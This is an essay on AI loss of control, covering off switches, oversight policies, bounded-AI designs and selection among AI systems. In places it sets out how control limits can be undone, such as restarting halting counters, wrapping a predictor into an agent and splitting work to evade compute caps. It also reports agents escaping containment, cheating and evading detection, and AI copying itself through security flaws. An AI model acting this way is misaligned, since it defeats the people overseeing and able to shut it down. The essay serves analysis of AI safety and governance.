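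Ashby set such tables aside because they made the regulator's game too easy to be interesting. But he also gave a more general form of the law, which subtracts any variety that the situation absorbs without the regulator's help. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering. They point out that the popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls, is false in general because it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. If cutting the power leads to the same safe result whatever has gone wrong, it absorbs all ten bits of disturbance. The minimum variety of outcomes is then 10 − 10 − 0 = 0 bits, even if cutting the power is all the overseer can do.

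A reliable off switch is a serious answer to step 5. When Petillo compares the control needed with the control available, he assumes that someone has to steer the AI away from every dangerous effect. Overseers who can reliably shut the AI off need far less control, and the amount they need doesn't grow as the AI becomes more complicated.

The overseers would still have to decide when to use the switch. They would only be choosing between stopping the system and letting it run, but choosing well may require a lot of information. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs on one day in 10,000, and that the overseers' alarm also goes off on 1% of safe days. They would shut the system down between three and four times a year, and only about one shutdown in a hundred would be necessary. Human survival would be worth those interruptions, but after twenty years of false alarms, the people losing money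 from each shutdown would be asking for a less sensitive alarm.

Switching the machines off also has to be safe. When an earthquake struck Japan in 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically, as designed. Shutdown alone was not enough, because the fuel continued to give off heat. The tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling pumps, and all three cores melted.

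Something similar could happen with AI as people come to rely on it. Cutting the power to a chatbot is harmless, but if an AI ran the electricity grid, the hospitals and the delivery of food, cutting its power could kill a great many people, and who died would depend on what else was going wrong that day. The entries in the last column of the table would then no longer be the same. AI Frontiers' commentary describes such a scenario, in which AGI becomes part of nearly every institution while people are still debating what to do about it, and by the time they want to change course, no human institution can do so quickly. People could lose a usable off switch by becoming dependent on the machines, even if the machines still needed people for every repair. Overseers could delay this by keeping manual systems in working order, just as hospitals keep paper records for when their computers fail.

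Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define "shutdown instructability", a version of the idea that an agent should follow an overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. They prove that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. But the property belongs to the agent, so it is a form of internal control and, unlike a power cable that people own, depends on the AI's willingness to obey. If selection could wear away an AI's other safeguards, as Landry and Ellen believe, it could wear away this one too.

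### Oversight of AI that still needs people

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes policies that some AI developers already have for noticing a loss of control. Meta's 2026 policy concentrates on ways the company could lose its ability to understand and oversee its systems, and lists abilities that could contribute to this, such as carrying out AI research autonomously or recognising when they are being evaluated. xAI measures tendencies that might make a loss of control more likely, such as deception and sycophancy. The South Korean company NAVER reviews what its models can do whenever their performance improves greatly.

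A company that finds a worrying tendency in a model can withhold the model without first finding the cause. But under policies like these, developers judge their own products by their own standards and can respond only to faults they find in testing.

A developer's power to stop a model also depends on where the model runs. According to AI Frontiers' commentary, a company that offers AI through its own platform can monitor how customers use it and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer do either. Soon after each release of Meta's Llama models, users were sharing versions without the safeguards. These copies still depend on people to supply computers and electricity, but no single overseer can shut them all down. A central overseer can therefore lose the power to stop an AI long before the AI is self-sufficient.

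An overseer with an off switch needs only a warning that is right often enough, not a full explanation, so partial understanding of a system is more useful for stopping it than for steering it. But reading a model's internal activity could reveal only what the model represents, which limits its use against the distant effects that worry Landry and Ellen. If nothing in the machinery represents a slow change in the soil or the air, even a perfect translation of its activity would contain no warning of that change, and the overseers would need their own instruments to detect it.

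Governments could also require companies to admit outside auditors. Their usefulness would depend on what they could do when they found a fault. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that rules such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight without a consistent concept of oversight and control. A company might satisfy a vague rule by having somebody read reports. An auditor who can publish findings has some influence, and one who can order a company to switch off its servers has much more. Both have power over the company, which can act on the AI because it pays for the electricity and employs the technicians.

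If an AI depends on people to maintain its hardware, the people who control that hardware can stop it even if they understand it poorly. But every AI system that people oversaw in 2026 was dependent in this way and would eventually have stopped working without maintenance. Nobody has tested oversight on a system that could keep running without people. Ten more years of success with dependent systems would not test this either, because the overseers would still have their strongest power, control of the hardware.

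### When the machines own the switch

A self-sufficient AI is *able* to run without people, but it may not be doing so. For example, an automated industrial zone might have its own mines and chip factories but get all its electricity through one cable from a government power station. The machines could build and run their own power station, but the government has not allowed it. As long as they don't have one, the overseers can stop everything by cutting the cable, which is as simple as stopping a dependent system.

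However, the overseers must now also make sure that nobody builds another source of power. The machines could build one in many ways and in many places, so preventing it is much more like steering than stopping. The overseers can avoid some of this work by being overcautious, for example by cutting the cable whenever inspectors find any unauthorised generator. They would then rely on inspectors succeeding every year for as long as the zone existed.

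Ordinary engineering would also work against them. Data centres already have backup generators because their customers expect them to keep running when the grid fails. Engineers responsible for reliability look for and remove any single fault that could stop the whole system, and an off switch is such a fault, put there on purpose. Each improvement in reliability could seem sensible, like the procedures that the slow executive's staff invent, but together they would leave the overseers without a switch. Selection could have the same effect without engineers, since the machines that kept running through a shutdown would be the ones left to copy.

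Once the machines had their own power stations and factories, the government would have to seize or destroy many separate sites instead of taking a single action. Suppose there are 1,000 self-sufficient sites, and each crew has a 99% chance of shutting down its site. The chance that every crew succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten sites would survive, and if their number doubled every year, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven years.

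The situation need not be hopeless. On the same figures, crews that returned after one year would find about 20 sites and have an 82% chance of eliminating them all. Smallpox also copies itself, and health workers eradicated it without stopping every infection at the first attempt. They kept returning until the virus had nowhere left to spread. AI Frontiers' commentary instead compares AGI that has spread beyond control to the cane toad and the zebra mussel, invasive species that people have found extremely hard to remove. Smallpox infected only people, and its symptoms made it easy to find. The size of a machine population's mines and factories might make it easy to find too, but unlike a virus or a toad, it could understand what the crews were doing and prepare for their return.

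To succeed, the crews would also have to keep their own strength while the machines grew. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four conditions for being in control: the ability to set goals, a working control loop, enough variety in the available responses, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned. The third covers physical power, reach and the time needed to react. A parliament that had lost these could still pass a law ordering the machines to stop, but the law would have no effect.

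The harm that Landry predicts would build up over centuries, mostly after the machines had stopped needing people. By the time inspectors could measure it, people might have lost the ability to shut the machines down generations earlier. They would therefore have to intervene when the machines began to acquire their own power and parts, while the air was still clean, the economy was growing and every safety test was going well.

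An overseer who followed this rule would in effect be enforcing a ban on machines that people cannot stop. The ban would be narrower than Petillo's, because it would allow machinery that could run itself as long as people held something it could not replace. How long people could keep hold of it is uncertain, and inspectors would have a much easier job if the machines were designed from the start to be incapable of replacing it.

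## AI designed to stop, or never to act on its own

Landry and Ellen's argument is about machines that maintain themselves, keep learning in new environments, act without waiting for people and run for centuries. It doesn't cover a system that lacks even one of these features, though such a system may be dangerous for other reasons. Four proposals for bounded AI leave out these features to varying degrees, although their designers mostly had other dangers in mind.

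### Programs that provably stop

No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will finish; this is known as the halting problem. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that engineers start with a few operations they have proved will finish, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property, instead of trying to check arbitrary programs. Every program built this way would also finish. Engineers could build infinitely many such programs, though not every possible program.

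Neural networks already nearly meet the requirement that an AI always stop. Each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always produces an output. Guaranteeing that a language model stops is slightly harder, because it generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do. Developers deal with this by cutting the model off after a fixed number of pieces.

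If a program always finishes, engineers can in principle find out whether it behaves well by running it on every possible input. This is rarely practical. A message of 40 eight-bit characters is 320 bits long, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible messages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the network's outputs with a second program, the judge. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a substitute answer that the judge is known to accept. As long as both programs always finish, no rejected output can be released, however badly the network behaves.

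This guarantee is real, but it covers only the judge's verdicts, and somebody would still have to show that those verdicts are right about the world. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge is correct, and they say that defining such a judge is the main difficulty. For an AI that ran mines and factories, the judge would have to identify orders that would do harm decades later, and Ellen doubts that any machinery can simulate the world that well. The judge would also have to assess orders in combination. If it approved generators one at a time, it might approve a thousand of them, enough to pollute a whole region's air.

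Stopping a program also does not stop what it has already set in motion. A program could order a chemical plant in its first minute and halt on schedule, and the plant would still run. Halting protects against the danger Landry describes only if the physical machinery also stops or cannot continue without the program.

The guarantee is also easy to lose when developers turn a model into an agent. An agent usually runs a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Each pass may finish even if the loop never ends. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole loop, which would eventually force the system into a final state that no input could make it leave. They suggest only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine every one.

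They also suggest making it increasingly costly for the agent to continue, by giving it the goal of maximising

U = R − αe^(βt)

where *R* is the reward for what it has achieved, *t* is how long it has been running, and α and β set how fast the cost grows. If *R* can never exceed 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the cost exceeds any possible reward after about 46 hours. Melo and colleagues describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. But it works only if the agent really pursues *U*, and their paper starts from the worry that a trained model may pursue something other than the goal its developers gave it. A counter is safer because it works whatever the agent is trying to do.

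This design prevents an AI from running indefinitely. It also rules out tasks that take longer than the counter allows, and the filter will sometimes replace a useful answer with a safe but useless one. Melo and colleagues compare the limit to biological mortality, which also suggests a gap in it. Organisms die, but life has continued for billions of years because they reproduce first. Similarly, a program that started a copy of itself before halting would obey its own counter while its descendants ran forever, so the limit has to cover copies too.

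In reply to Melo and colleagues, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that engineers can, in principle, check a single fixed system that halts, though the check may take impossibly long. Its objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. If a method of self-modification would make at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety.

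Engineers can avoid this theorem's result by permitting only a small, fixed set of modifications. They can also pause the system to recheck it after each change, but this makes it less available and may be very slow. The paper presents these as sacrifices and concludes that only narrow AI, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a safe AGI, but it largely supports the approach of bounded AI designers, who have already given up open-ended learning.

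### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, whose Turing Award-winning research helped create modern AI, wants to build a system that understands the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

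It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect and weights each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival must fit the data 1,024 times better to be weighted equally. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If one theory gives a new drug a 20% chance of damaging the liver, and an equally well-supported theory gives it a 0% chance, the answer is 10%. A model trained in the ordinary way might rely on the second theory alone and miss the danger.

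Developers usually train language models to imitate human writing and then reward answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended, so Scientist AI would learn from data that separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said this. The AI would have to explain why the company said it, which might be because the product is safe or because the company wants to sell it.

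The training would also never reward the AI for the consequences of its predictions. A forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn that predicting a bank run can cause one. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of past data, so causing a bank run could not improve its score. Developers also could not choose between two versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out after release. People could still ask the AI what would happen if they published a forecast.

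The main result since then comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They surround the predictor with a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would add more than an acceptable amount of risk despite the guardrail, and they prove that

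chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that could result from setting a network's numbers at random can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

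The proof is short, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot has 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred misjudged any given exchange, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that misjudged every exchange would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the errors might well share a cause. For example, a predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery could misjudge thousands of exchanges. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

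The theorem also addresses a different danger from the one that worries Landry and Ellen. It concerns predictors that develop hidden goals and excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, but Ellen worries about side effects that nobody has measured. If the data contained no sign that an industrial chemical slowly makes people infertile, an honest predictor might rate it as safe, and the guardrail would let it through. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model used in this way would have to forecast human society as well as the physical world, which makes such gaps more likely.

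Small risks can also compound. If each answer could raise the odds of a disaster by 1%, a thousand answers could multiply those odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it to developers to show, for each use, that the total risk stays acceptable.

Scientist AI lacks the autonomy that the impossibility argument assumes. The system could run indefinitely and learn from new data, but it could not repair a machine or order a spare part. People or other machines would have to do everything that involves acting, which is a serious commercial disadvantage. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

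The design is also at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what data preparation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves the experiments to future work. In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero (2026), announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the core components at scale.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes allowing AI to have a great deal of one or two of these but not all three. A self-driving car is autonomous within a narrow job. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at its task but can do little else. A chatbot can be knowledgeable about almost everything and still wait for a person to tell it what to do next. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to transform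 medicine, science and education.

To enforce the distinction, Aguirre proposes caps on computation. One would limit the total used to train a model, which largely determines how capable it becomes. Another would limit the computation used to run it, and so how fast it can work. Governments would write the caps into law and require chips to have security features similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

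The cap on running speed would help with the problem of the slow executive, because an AI that thought no faster than people would give them time to respond. But a company could regain much of the lost speed by dividing the work among many systems, each below the cap. To prevent this, regulators would have to count cooperating systems as one, and it may be hard to tell which systems are cooperating.

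Aguirre would also make developers who combined all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers who stayed within the limits would receive some protection from this liability. The rule might work well against accidents that lead to lawsuits, but it would do little about a harm that appeared after 300 years, when the company and its insurers no longer existed.

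The proposal removes autonomy from highly capable general systems, but it does not directly rule out self-maintenance. Bacteria maintain and reproduce themselves without intelligence. Machinery that mined ore, made its own parts and gradually adapted to its surroundings could be much less intelligent than a person and still meet Ellen's definition of self-sufficiency. Aguirre's limits would still probably delay self-sufficient AI, because producing chips from raw materials takes such a wide range of skills. But a law aimed at the danger of self-sufficient AI would need to mention self-maintenance explicitly.

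The limits would mean giving up AI that could replace whole workforces, which many companies hope to sell. But Aguirre allows that humanity might eventually choose to build more independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

Competition could weaken the limit on autonomy without anyone breaking a rule. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers. The executive's own AI repeatedly gives good advice, and works in ways the executive can no longer follow. Eventually the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead", although the AI still formally needs permission to act.

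### Drexler's services

The idea of dividing AI into limited parts is older than today's agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought AI was more likely to develop as a growing collection of services than as the single, self-improving superintelligent agent that many researchers then expected. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and a third might check the designs.

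Together, these services could do anything that a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. AI research could therefore speed up enormously without any system rewriting itself. Each service would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop, and people would decide what the services were for. Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent with broad, long-term goals of its own, though he did not claim that nobody would build agents.

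Part of this forecast has held up well. Companies sell AI by the task, and AI systems routinely use search engines, calculators and other models. But the leading companies have also built general-purpose agents, which are given a goal and work out the steps themselves. One model can write a program, test it and fix it, while Drexler might have expected several separate services to do this.

The results have included some of the behaviour Drexler hoped to avoid. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyber attacks.

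In Drexler's design, no single service is autonomous or runs indefinitely, but the collection of services might be autonomous and run indefinitely. This matters because Ellen's argument is about the whole population of machines. Services that mined quartz, made chips and built data centres could keep one another going for centuries even if each stopped after every job, just as the lining of the human gut lasts for decades although most of its cells survive for only a few days. Ellen's argument would apply to such a collection unless people performed at least one essential service themselves.

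When work is divided among several services, somebody has to break the project into tasks, and information gets lost at each handover. A single agent that remembers the whole project avoids much of this, which partly explains why customers want agents.

### Turning tools into agents

All four proposals face the objection that people can assemble harmless tools into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could do this with Scientist AI. The user's software queries Scientist AI for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and repeats the process. A competent programmer could write this loop in an afternoon. The combined system has a goal even though Scientist AI itself never acquires one.

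Developers have strong incentives to build AI that acts on its own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system that has to wait for a person will lose to one that can act immediately. An agent can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to perform, so it may learn faster than a tool.

| Limit | How someone could undo it |
| --- | --- |
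| A counter that halts the program | Restart the program automatically and give it the notes from its last run |
| A predictor that cannot act | Ask it what an agent would do, and have other software do it |
| Caps on computation | Find more efficient algorithms, or spread the work over many systems |
| Services with limited tasks | Let one service set tasks for all the others and check their work |

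Melo and colleagues would put the counter around the entire system, including any software that restarts the model. This would prevent an engineer from accidentally creating an agent that runs forever, but it would not stop an owner from deliberately removing the counter.

Bengio proposes that Scientist AI supervise the agents people build, including agents built from Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and block the risky ones, and it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it supervised. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organisation is itself researching agentic versions, so it does not assume that AI will remain a mere tool. The advantage of this approach is that the goals would be in ordinary software that auditors can read, rather than hidden among the billions of numbers in a neural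 network. But the safety theorem does not cover the agents, and somebody with bad intentions could leave out the supervisor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that no technical measure is enough on its own and also calls for laws and international treaties.

Aguirre relies on the law from the start. His caps would restrict what people could do with the hardware, and strict liability would make a dangerous combination expensive even when it was technically easy. This is probably the best way to restrain large companies, which need many chips and have money to lose. It would be less effective against small groups once efficient models could run on ordinary computers.

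Drexler replied with an essentially economic argument that there would be less reason to build powerful agents with open-ended goals if services could meet people's needs. This answer has fared worst of the four. Companies built general agents as soon as they could, because customers would pay for them.

The objection is therefore strong against limits on autonomy and running time, which a few lines of code can undo, but much weaker against a limit on self-maintenance. Code alone cannot give a chatbot the mine, power station and chip factory it would need to maintain itself. Somebody would have to build these and the robots to run them, which would take years and be hard to hide.

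This suggests a design that isn't central to any of the four proposals. Engineers could build machines that need a part only people make, such as a chip from a factory that the machines don't run and lack the equipment to copy. The machines might be autonomous, general and very intelligent, and so dangerous in other ways, but they would wear out if people stopped supplying the part. To undo the limit, someone would have to build a second factory. But people would have to maintain the factory and the necessary skills for as long as they wanted the machines, and a war that destroyed the factory would eventually shut down everything that relied on the machines.

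## Would selection still act on AI that people maintain?

Machines that need people to make their parts could still change through selection, as maize did. Farmers bred maize from a wild grass by choosing which plants to sow, though it cannot scatter its own seeds and would soon disappear if they stopped planting it. Substrate-needs convergence, the claim that selection will lead AI to create conditions people cannot survive, is about machinery that sustains itself. If people's choices about which AI to copy had the same result, bounded AI would not avoid the danger and a ban on self-sufficient AI would be too narrow.

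### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must survive or spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes or individuals that can repair themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, applies the conditions to AI and describes competition between web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals, Microsoft retired it in 2022, and its successor runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. This selection happened even though browsers don't maintain the computers they run on.

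AI systems vary, but random copying errors cause little of that variation. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) report in *The Selfish Machine?* that cells initially miscopy about one letter of DNA in 100,000, and that proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one error per ten billion letters. A computer that copied a 16-trillion-bit model at the lower rate would flip about 1,600 bits. But checksums catch practically all such errors, since a 256-bit checksum would miss only about one random change in 10⁷⁷.

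People create the variation by changing AI systems on purpose. Developers retrain their models, companies give the same model different instructions and tools, and users choose between the results. Checksums protect copies of a modified model from errors as well as they protect copies of the original. Accurate copying therefore helps selection, because a successful variant doesn't degrade as it spreads. AIs may eventually make the changes themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case by replacing random mutation with deliberate design.

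Even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones because, as Hendrycks points out, it reuses the data, designs and training methods that worked for them. Selection may not require copying at all. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) reports simulations in which a population evolves only because some members last longer than others. An old AI system that nobody copies but people are afraid to switch off would have this kind of advantage.

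Boudry and Friederich reply that AI meets Lewontin's conditions only in a weak sense. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers make large leaps instead of many small changes. They argue that the more this happens, the less natural selection explains. That is a good reason not to expect AI to evolve as animals do. But selection can act on features even when it is unclear which model descends from which, because a feature still spreads when companies copy it from a rival.

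### A 20% advantage

Some variants of AI that people maintain can still spread more than others, depending on what people buy. Suppose companies run 1,000 copies each of two customer-service agents, A and B, neither of which can replace even a fan in its own server. If companies' purchases multiply the ratio of A to B by 1.2 every month, there will be 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9 copies of A for every copy of B after a year, so A will have about 90% of the total. After two years it will have about 99%.

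The calculation is the same whatever the reason for A's advantage. A might give better answers, cost less, flatter its users or be harder to uninstall.

The companies can also change their minds. After six months A has about 75% of the total. If customers then discover that A has been lying to them, and companies start copying B 1.2 times as often as A, the two have equal shares again by the end of the year. People outside a self-sufficient AI might not be able to reverse the selection of its parts in this way.

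### Breeding and running wild

Hendrycks argues that competition will select for AI that serves itself at people's expense. In one example, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it usually makes more money, and other companies copy it. Similarly, an agent deeply embedded in a company's daily work will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish because of what they do, even if they don't intend anything.

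He thinks the industry has already given up some safety for performance. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Today's models learn from data and acquire abilities that surprise their developers. This shows that the industry gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that buyers select for deception or a desire for power.

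Hendrycks also fears a different outcome than Landry and Ellen do. He worries that people will lose control to selfish AIs, not that machines will need an atmosphere people can't breathe. He does not consider losing control inevitable, either, and proposes better-designed goals, limits on what AIs can do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI satisfies Lewontin's conditions even when people decide which systems to copy, but the selfishness of wild animals comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody decides what reproduces. Dogs satisfy the conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient, partly by killing the ones that bit people. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI must be safe, since an army could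 breed weapons just as some breeders have produced fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without supervision, like feral animals, could be a grave danger.

They cite aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed lapses in the airline's security and helped bankrupt it. However, a crash is sudden, and everyone knows whose aircraft it was. Passengers put much less pressure on airlines to reduce exhaust, which harms people who never bought a ticket.

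Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which people do not. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic fault. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a model has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 test runs without showing it. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the fault will appear about a thousand times a day.

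Müller and colleagues would put AI's reproduction under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says this control must be "absolute and complete". Maarten Boudry thinks this demand exaggerates the danger of having many breeders. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes bred crops and dogs in many directions. A single type of selfish AI is therefore less likely to win everywhere. But buyers with different tastes may all prefer a lower price, so any trait that usually comes with a lower price could spread through every part of the market.

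### Evolution in the laboratory

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied selection for low cost in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, one of the few experiments on evolving language-model agents. They gave populations of 20 agents a hard multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, they replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

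In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer and had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market had no penalty for mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or piece of text, an agent wrote. The agents began by writing about 310 tokens a round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in the fifth round. By the end they were writing 160, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%.

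The agents became less accurate even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, and the market selected for prompts that prevented this. One surviving prompt included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have been scheming, because the experimenters never told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

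Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a group in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that group rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewriting rather than selection. Rewriting cannot explain the collapse in the second market, because on its own it seemed to raise accuracy. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

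The experiment shows that selection can produce a harmful trait that nobody wanted or paid for. But its market was much cruder than a real one, where customers would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best to work that customers cannot check, such as a long report on a subject they know little about.

Older experiments come closer to blind selection but are further from deployed AI. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processing time. Mutation produced parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. If the parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*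 (2025) notes that symbiosis also appeared.

Ray designed the first replicator, but replicators can also arise without a designer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled simulated environments with random programs, none of which could copy itself. The best-known version had 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined program, which could rewrite itself, and split it back into two. The experimenters set no goal or reward, but self-copying programs tended to appear and take over, even without random mutation.

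This result shows how copying can begin, but programs in that environment could freely overwrite one another, which ordinary operating systems are built to prevent. The programs were also tiny and had no effect outside the simulation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current practice. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them and tests each version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see such systems as moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right about that system, but choosing the tests does not determine which untested traits are inherited along with the selected ones.

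### Does adoption favour effects that kill people?

As long as people do the copying, an AI that kills its users loses the people who would have copied it. This protects people from the worst outcomes less than it seems to. In the example of the two agents, suppose each copy belongs to one user and companies shut it down when that user dies.

| Deaths each month | A's share after a year |
| --- | --- |
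| None | 90% |
| 1% of A's users | 89% |
| One in six of A's users | 50% |
| 1% of all users, whether they use A or B | 90% |

If nobody noticed, an agent that killed 1% of its users every month would still take over the market, despite killing more than a tenth of them in a year. It would have to kill one in six each month to lose its advantage. In reality, people would notice long before that and stop using the agent because they understood the danger, not because its users had died out. This protection depends on people connecting the deaths with the product.

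The last row matters more for extinction. Suppose A's data centres release a pollutant that harms everyone equally. It kills B's users as fast as A's, so it does not affect A's share. Hendrycks makes the general point that evolution does not work for the good of the species. Even if every AI system depended on people, selection among the systems would not discourage a harm they all shared.

Successful products have done both kinds of harm. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking, but usually after those people have bought them for decades, and by then younger people have started smoking. Leaded petrol mostly harmed people other than the driver who chose it. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to stop using it in cars, did so only in 2021.

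However, neither product spread because it was deadly. People smoked for the nicotine, and an equally satisfying but harmless cigarette would have sold at least as well. Lead prevented engines from knocking, and refiners switched to other additives when governments required it. Adoption can spread lethal effects when they accompany something people want, as wrong answers accompanied low costs in Pilgrim's market, but lethality itself does not make a product more likely to be adopted. Selection among maintained AIs therefore mostly neither favours nor removes harm that people do not notice. This is dangerous, but it does not push steadily towards extinction.

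AI's dependence on people also limits the harm. Cotra and Lee's rough guess is that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, so if some effect of AI were killing everyone, the machines would begin to break down while millions of people were still alive. The breakdown would not help if the harm were already irreversible, for example if a long-lasting poison had spread everywhere before anyone fell ill. But ordinary industry could cause such a disaster too, and selection among AIs would not be what made it lethal.

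AI might also spread without permission while people still maintained the hardware. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They add that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour the ones that evade removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

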